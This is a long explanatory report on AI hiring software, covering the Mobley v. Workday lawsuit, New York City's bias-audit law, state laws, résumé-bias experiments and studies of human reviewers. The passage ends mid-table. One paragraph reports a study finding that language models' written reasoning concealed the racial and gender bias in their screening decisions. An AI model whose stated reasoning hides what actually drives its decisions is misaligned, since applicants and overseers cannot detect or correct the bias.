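Nobody has a firm count of how often hiring software rejects applications before a person sees them. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a survey in which 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools rejected "up to 50%" of applications at that stage, which could mean 5% or 50%.

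The lawsuit concerns three Workday features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the résumé, compares them, and labels the applicant "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job. Fetch searches for people, including past applicants, whom a recruiter might consider for an open job. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. Employers choose whether to turn the features on.

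Each feature could affect an applicant without her knowledge. Lena, an invented applicant, has run payroll for a small firm for ten years, but her résumé says "looked after wages". If Candidate Skills Match doesn't recognize this as payroll experience and labels her "low", the recruiter may never open her file. If Fetch leaves her out of a search six months later, she won't get a rejection.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff and that the AI therefore favors similar people, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies this.

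### Suing the vendor

US job discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software company is neither. Mobley made several arguments that the laws still covered Workday, with support from the EEOC. The EEOC's brief argued that an AI vendor could be directly liable, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted one of Mobley's theories, that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Courts elsewhere had held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer gives it a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as hiring or firing. Rejecting applicants is one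 of those jobs, and Lin saw nothing in the statutes that treated software differently from a person doing the same work.

She also explained that the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommend some candidates and reject others.

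At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer who didn't know this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Unless the vendor could be sued as an agent, nobody would be liable. I think this gap is the best argument for vendor liability. A vendor can find and fix a flaw that affects all its customers, whereas each customer sees only its own applicants.

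Lin rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. Mobley had found the job advertisements himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. He can bring those claims again if he finds evidence of intent.

His disparate impact claims survived. Such claims do not require proof of intent, and private plaintiffs can still bring them despite the Justice Department's 2026 opinion.

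At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the claim is plausible. Lin relied on the number and timing of the rejections. Mobley applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. That suggests software rejected him, but not which part of the software did. If he had failed a knock-out question that the employer wrote, the software would have worked like the spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable for that rejection.

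The number of rejections is also weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks. The plaintiffs say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application had a 7.6% chance of an offer, someone who sent 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting none. If they applied only for popular jobs, with a 2% chance each, their chance of getting none would be about 13%. Among the millions of people who use the system, many will be rejected many times in a row even without discrimination. To win, the plaintiffs will need statistics that compare groups.

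### Applicants aged 40 and over

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other older applicants to join his age claim as a group, known as a collective. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". That phrase has three parts:

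1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday argued that the group had no members because its tools do not recommend anyone. Judge Lin answered that a "low" label from Candidate Skills Match could count as a denied recommendation, but she left the exact cut-off to the parties. She also ruled that members need not show they were qualified for the jobs, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still matter later for damages.

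The order's only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify possible members. Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period and that hundreds of millions of people might be invited to join. Lin answered that the definition would narrow the group and that the scale of the alleged wrong was no reason to withhold notice. In July 2025 she added applicants whom HiredScore's features had scored, and in December she approved a plan for sending notices, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* More than 15,000 people have joined.

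Their claim has a legal weakness unrelated to AI. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin disagrees. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately. If Workday loses at trial, it can presumably raise the point then, and a higher court could end the age claims without considering how the software works.

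### The 2026 rulings

In late 2025, Mobley added three more named plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination to the complaint. An order of 6 March 2026 on the enlarged complaint drew a lot of commentary, but Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* summed up its effect as "not much, carry on". The order gave the plaintiffs another chance to connect their California claims to conduct in California.

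They succeeded on 22 June. Lin ruled that Workday could be liable under California law because it allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The law can therefore protect applicants who live outside California. Workday can also be liable without anyone first proving a case against one of its customers.

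She also allowed a disability claim based on proxies. The plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has asthma and has survived cancer, and says the software can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. According to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), gaps in employment history are one such sign. A tool that favors unbroken careers could therefore disadvantage people who have been ill without using any health data.

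A May ruling on evidence may matter more than any of these. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided that Workday does not have to hand over the data from its own bias tests (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the data. Workday's public statements that it tests for bias did not waive the privilege.

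Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain it on demand. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. She urged the parties to reach an agreement. But she ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

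### Workday's November filings

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes of applicants, who would be included without signing up. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer turns on and configures the features and that recruiters and managers choose whom to reject, so a court would have to examine agency job by job. It also says that there is no single practice for a court to judge, because two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data.

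Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained don't include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the disparities.

The plaintiffs have to prove their case, so these problems are serious, but they do not show that the software is fair. An applicant rarely knows whether software scored her, and Workday or its customers hold the records that would settle it. Workday's claim that recruiters decide depends on how much recruiters rely on the labels, which has been tested in experiments on recruiters who work with AI recommendations.

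Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail at any employer. Suppose a biased tool cut a group's chance of an offer from 7.6% to 5.3%, an impact ratio of 0.7. At least 92% of the group's applications would fail with or without the tool, so an applicant could not detect the bias from her own rejections. Comparing thousands of applicants at employers with and without the feature could reveal it.

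| Issue | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Workday as an agent of employers | Allowed to proceed |
| Workday as an employment agency | Dismissed |
| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed, unless new evidence appears |
| Disparate impact on Black, older and disabled applicants and women | Allowed to proceed |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Dismissed because the plaintiff added it without permission |
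| Claims under California law | Allowed to proceed |
| Collective of applicants aged 40 and over | Preliminary, with Workday's request to end it pending |
| Nationwide classes | Request pending |

Lin will hear both pending requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims separately, and few people would do that over a job they didn't get.

### The same résumé, scored ten times

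Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two smaller products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. Its *Humanless Resources* describes how the group created ten identical job listings and ten identical candidates, then sent one candidate to each listing. The group did this for a legal officer role and a technologist role.

Talenteria gave ten identical candidates for legal officer scores ranging from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The researchers then set a pass mark of 6, which two of the ten should have missed. The software also applied the pass mark inconsistently, rejecting two technologists who had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Manatal was more consistent and gave eight of the ten technologists the same 28% match.

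Both products rated résumés higher when ChatGPT had written them from the job description. On Talenteria, the technologist's own résumé scored between 1.9 and 3.3, while nearly all the ChatGPT versions scored 4.57, even though they still had a blank template in place of the candidate's degree. Keyword matching probably explains this, so an applicant can gain more by copying the advertisement than by describing her work.

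For the knock-out question, the employer's model answer listed Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript, and the candidate named Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL. Talenteria gave the answer one star out of four and marked it "No match", though a technical recruiter would probably have invited the candidate to an interview. Talenteria's automated interviewer also gave inconsistent scores, from 4.9 to 6.0, to the same scripted answers for the legal officer job.

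Talenteria told the researchers that it had since moved to a newer model, changed its scoring and let recruiters override match scores. It also said that employers should not rely on its scores alone. Manatal did not reply. The tests covered free trial versions of two products with one original résumé per role, so they are weak evidence about the industry and no evidence about Workday. They also did not compare groups, though random variation can deny an applicant an interview without favouring any group. An employer can easily check for this variation by submitting the same résumé several times, and can reduce the problem by averaging the scores and having a person read the borderline cases.

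### Changing the name on a résumé

Researchers usually test a model for bias by changing only the name on a résumé. If the scores differ consistently, the name must be the cause. The best-known early warning about hiring software came from a tool at Amazon rather than from such an experiment. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon had already abandoned the project by then. Mobley's complaint cites it as an example of a neutral-looking tool with unequal effects.

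Experiments on newer models have had mixed results. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank résumés by how similar their text is to a job description. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11%. These are percentages of statistical tests, so they do not measure how much an individual applicant would lose.

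Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) asked five language models, including GPT-4o, to score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Women got higher scores than men with similar résumés, and Black men got lower ones. They estimate that these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate had seemed to remove models' bias. When Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic details, such as the company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. The models could also infer race from a candidate's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and his graduation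 year, 1995, which indicates his approximate age.

Age has received less attention. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write and rate résumés. It portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men and gave its highest ratings to older men. This suggests that software does not always prefer the young, but a model's ratings of résumés it wrote itself only indirectly test how it would treat real ones.

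Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. The results still show that an employer can't assume the direction of a bias, because it varies with the model, the instructions and the details of the job. A test on a résumé alone can also miss a bias that appears in actual use.

### AI interviews with human decisions

The most encouraging evidence for hiring software comes from a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025). They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire.

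Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers. They were 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. They were also about half as likely to report gender discrimination by the interviewer. Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Some people ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and some interviews had technical problems.

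The AI probably helped by covering the relevant topics more consistently, which gave recruiters better information. The result supports using software to conduct standard interviews for entry-level jobs, but not to score the answers, as Talenteria's interviewer did. It may not apply to senior jobs, where interviews depend more on following up on unexpected answers.

### Are the tools fairer than recruiters?

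Workday's website has advertised "equitable" AI recommendations, and the company says its technology uses only qualifications, not protected traits. But an applicant's college or a gap in their employment can be a proxy for those traits.

Vendors' stronger argument is that recruiters discriminate too. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent more than 80,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with White names. An and colleagues estimated gaps of about the same size for language models, but the two studies measured different outcomes, and some of the companies may have used hiring software. On this evidence, some tools are probably fairer than some recruiters, but no one has shown that hiring software is fairer in general.

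Software has two advantages over recruiters. A researcher can run the same résumé through it a thousand times with different names, and a developer who finds a bias can try to correct it for everyone at once. Karvonen and Marks cut the gaps in their experiment to below 2.5% by removing the parts of the models' internal processing that tracked race and gender. But an uncorrected bias can also reach everyone at once. Kline and colleagues found that a fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, so an applicant could do better by applying elsewhere. Applying elsewhere wouldn't help her if most employers used the same biased tool with the same settings.

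These advantages matter only if someone runs the tests and outsiders can see the results. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. That may well be true, but it has persuaded a judge that its bias-testing data are confidential legal material. A company is entitled to that protection in court, but applicants and employers who cannot see the data have no good reason to accept the tests as proof of fairness.

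## New York City's bias audit law and the state laws that followed

Workday can withhold the data from its own bias tests, but New York City requires employers that use certain screening tools to publish test results. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. No government had previously required such audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

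### Which tools need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that produces a score, label, ranking or recommendation, but only if a computer at least partly determined which data to use or how much weight to give them. The law therefore doesn't cover knock-out questions that an employer writes or programs that only transcribe interviews.

The output must also carry enough weight in the decision. It does so if the employer:

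- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion from other evidence, including a person's judgement

An employer that ranks applicants only by a résumé scorer's output needs an audit, but one that buys the same scorer and tells recruiters to give the score and work experience equal weight does not. Applicants can't tell which way an employer uses the score.

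The law applies to screening at any stage, but only for people who have applied for a specific job. An employer that uses software to search a résumé bank or invite applications does not need an audit for that use.

The employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use a covered tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, at least ten business days before using it. A general notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

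### From selection rates to impact ratios

The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. These rows come from the city's sample audit of a résumé screener:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
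| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The selection rate is 42.04% for Black men (95 of 226) and 52.18% for White men (215 of 412), the most selected group. Dividing the first rate by the second gives Black men an impact ratio of 0.81. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

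The employer must post the counts, rates and ratios on its website, say where the data came from, and give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. Auditors must not guess those traits. They normally use records of real applicants, but can use test data if there are too few records.

A bad audit result has no automatic consequence under the law. In the city's other sample audit, of a tool that scores "culture fit", 25% of Asian women scored above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though the employer might face a claim under discrimination law.

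### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool could reject every applicant over 50, or everyone with an employment gap due to illness, and still have perfect impact ratios.

In the sample audit of the résumé screener, only the 17 Native American women have a ratio below the four-fifths mark of 0.8, and selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let the auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%. Omitting such small groups is statistically sensible, but audits may then never report on them, however the tool treats them. Combining several years of data would make their ratios more reliable.

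Pooling can hide a disparity too. Suppose an employer uses one tool for two jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Engineering | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 300 (33%) | 100 of 300 (33%) | 1.00 |

The audit would report a ratio of 1.00, and the women who applied to the call centre would never learn the ratio for that job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish pooled ratios from ratios for each position, and that the example in the guidance appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers.

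The median can mislead in a similar way. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if a recruiter reads only the top 50 résumés and 40 of them are from men, the ratio for having a résumé read is 0.25.

The audit does not test whether the scores predict good work, so a tool that scored applicants at random would usually look fair. It also leaves out qualified people who never applied.

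Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, drew on their work at the auditing company Eticas to list problems with the law, including the reliability of the data and the range of groups it covers. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

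### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, researchers had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, and they accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of cooks or cashiers.

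The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have posted a report that the students did not find. The paper's main explanation is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and nobody outside can check. It calls this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit does not show whether an employer complied. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

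Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. The tools may have been fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), thought that many tools on the market, possibly most, fell below that mark. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These accounts rely on the auditors' recollections, but they fit employers' incentives. A low published ratio is useful evidence in a lawsuit, and the law gives employers no benefit for posting it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, which can be much less than the cost of a discrimination case.

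A later search found few more. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they knew to be public by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits.

### The comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

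DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. DCWP had taken the names from Cornell's research and an American Civil Liberties Union list, both of which identified companies with published audits, so the city checked employers that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had published nothing.

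DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But so few complaints were getting through that it was in a poor position to know. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly, monitor the yearly audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had found. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because a better hotline doesn't help applicants who don't know that software scored them.

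Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become DCWP commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, he wants to regulate AI mainly by enforcing existing laws, which would suit Local Law 144 well. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early concerns, but most of the initiatives it describes involve prices, subscriptions and chatbots. It also advises employers to make an inventory of their hiring tools. Under *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the City Council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

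### What the states chose

No state among the four below copied New York's published yearly audit.

| Law | What it relies on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, civil rights rules | Liability, record-keeping | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act amendments | Liability, notice | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Liability, notice | Liability rule in force since October 2026, notices due from October 2027 |
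| Colorado, 2024 act | Duty to prevent discrimination, impact assessments | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California, privacy rules | Notice, opt-out, risk assessments | Notice and opt-out duties start on 1 January 2027 |

Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws in 2024. It would have required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems and to carry out impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose and risks. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first version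 "was pretty aggressive".

Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new law covers software that "materially influences" consequential decisions such as hiring. Companies must disclose that they use it and explain its role to people who get an unfavourable result. Those people can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). "Materially influences" is a wider test than New York's, but employers will still be the first to decide whether their software meets it.

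Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to require disclosure of AI use and ban discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as intent, and it forbids employers to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected trait. Such a state rule matters more than it would have a few years ago because federal agencies are retreating from disparate impact cases.

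California's Civil Rights Council applied existing discrimination law, including its protections for age and disability, to automated tools. Employers must keep the data from these tools for four years. A company that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent, the same theory that has allowed the Workday case to proceed. When someone sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results.

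Separate privacy rules in California will give applicants notice and, with exceptions, a right to opt out. The rules apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, so an employer can avoid them by giving a person real authority over the result.

Under Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May 2026, using an automated tool is not a defence to a discrimination complaint. Courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. Employers were probably already responsible for the tools they chose, so the clause mainly saves applicants from having to argue that they were.

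From October 2027, Connecticut employers must also tell applicants the tool's trade name, what personal data it uses and where the data come from. Employers can withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so and give the legal basis (ArentFox Schiff, *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*). The employment rules do not require a risk assessment (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*).

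### Audit, notice, assessment or liability

An audit is the only one of these methods that gives the public numbers before anyone sues. New York's version fails mostly because of its scope rule, which the city could fix. It could require every large employer to file a yearly statement reporting whether it uses a covered tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. A missing statement would then be a clear violation. The city could also collect the audits itself, since it currently keeps no central register.

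Notice is easy to give, but an applicant who learns that software will score her résumé can do little except apply anyway or look elsewhere. The explanation that Colorado's law requires after a rejection should be more useful, because she then has a specific result to dispute and perhaps an error to correct, such as a wrong date.

An impact assessment can cover questions that an audit leaves out, such as whether the tool measures anything the job needs. But the company usually assesses itself, and Dutch agencies neglected their assessments. Colorado repealed its requirement before any company had to comply, so nobody knows whether assessments would have worked better there.

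Liability is the broadest method because it can cover age and disability discrimination and simple knock-out rules, and an employer can't escape it by deciding that its software is not a covered tool. The testing provisions in California and Connecticut also avoid a perverse incentive in New York's law, because they let an employer use good tests in its defence. The employer will normally have to show those tests to the other side, since a party usually can't rely on evidence in court and keep it secret.

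Liability depends on somebody suing and obtaining the data. The plaintiffs in the Workday case have been litigating for almost four years and still lack applicants' ages. California's requirement to keep records for four years should make such cases easier to prove, if the applicant suspects software was involved. The best argument for also requiring notice is that it would tell applicants this, though notice achieves little alone.

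## Experiments on human review of machine recommendations

Colorado's new AI law, California's rule on denying medical care and EU data protection law all rely on human reviewers to notice when the software is wrong. In experiments with students, recruiters, bankers and admissions officers, reviewers often missed the software's errors.

### Two ways a review can fail

The first danger is automation bias, or trusting the machine over other evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested it in a flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers split 80 student volunteers into two groups. One group had only the flight instruments. The other also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The students without the computer did better.

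Psychologists distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's instruction although other information shows that it is wrong. A caseworker would make a commission error if he confirmed the cut to Dana's housing benefit even though he had proof that she had left her old job.

The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience.

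The other danger is selective following, also called selective adherence, in which reviewers accept the machine's advice when it fits their prejudices and override it when it doesn't. Suppose software flags ten Dutch and ten foreign claimants, and an official cancels five of the Dutch flags and none of the foreign ones. His agency sees that he rejects a quarter of the flags and may conclude that the review is working, although he has introduced a bias that the software did not have.

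A bail reform in Kentucky attached a recommended default to each risk score. Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable White ones (reported in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). Urging reviewers to override more often may reduce automation bias, but it would give judges like these more room to discriminate.

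### Screening résumés with a biased recommender

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to screen résumés. In each round, a participant read a job description and five men's résumés and had four minutes to choose three to interview. Two of the men were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the four qualified résumés were about equally good. Anyone who picked three qualified men had to take two from one group and one from the other, and the researchers counted how often the two were White.

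The first round had no AI advice. In later rounds participants saw recommendations that the researchers had scripted. Some were neutral, some recommended only one racial group, and some had a moderate bias, which the researchers copied from three real language models or reversed. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | How often participants favoured White candidates |
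|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Non-White candidates only | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups equally when they had no recommendations, but with a moderately biased recommender they reproduced its bias almost exactly. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," lead author Kyra Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). However, in the last two rows of the table, the bias was as obvious as it could be, and participants still followed it about 90% of the time.

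The design makes following the AI look worse than it might be in practice. When four candidates are equally good, a reviewer can reasonably use the recommendation to break the tie without hiring a weaker person. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers don't correct a bias between equally good candidates, but it doesn't show that they would pass over a clearly better one. Still, employers often choose between similar candidates, and a reviewer who sees one shortlist can't detect a moderate bias that shows up only across many shortlists.

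Some participants did not read carefully and picked the unqualified man in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%). The researchers excluded those rounds, so the published results describe the more attentive reviews. To match real screening, the researchers set a time limit that allowed about a minute per qualified résumé.

Distrust of the AI gave only partial protection. When the extreme version followed the stereotype, favouring White men for high-status jobs and non-White men for low-status ones, participants who called its recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by only about 4 percentage points on average. When it favoured the reverse, they shifted by about 49 points. They may have recognised only the familiar prejudice. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

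Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result supports running a larger trial but not adopting the test as training.

### Professionals in Germany and Italy

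The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a similar test on people who make such decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, built it in three steps:

1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to return. They served as the applicants for jobs and loans.
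2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones left them out.
3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. About a third worked alone, a third had a fair AI and a third had a generic one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

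Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans did not. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair AI, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

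The professionals did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this tendency to discount a machine's advice algorithm aversion. But even this weak influence turned a preference for women into a preference for men, so an employer can't assume that a biased tool has no effect on recruiters who often disagree with it.

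The experiment also tested whether the professionals followed the AI selectively, by checking whether preferences they had stated before seeing any applicants predicted their choices more strongly when an AI was involved. The preferences did not. The paper still concludes that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more when it agreed with them. The reported results support only the narrower claim that the professionals' prejudices affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

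In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The interview sample was small, and choosing strangers to do sums is very different from hiring.

### Shortlists at Denmark's largest job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex.

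They calculated the impact ratio for women compared with men, counting everyone with a CV available in the database.

| How candidates were chosen | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
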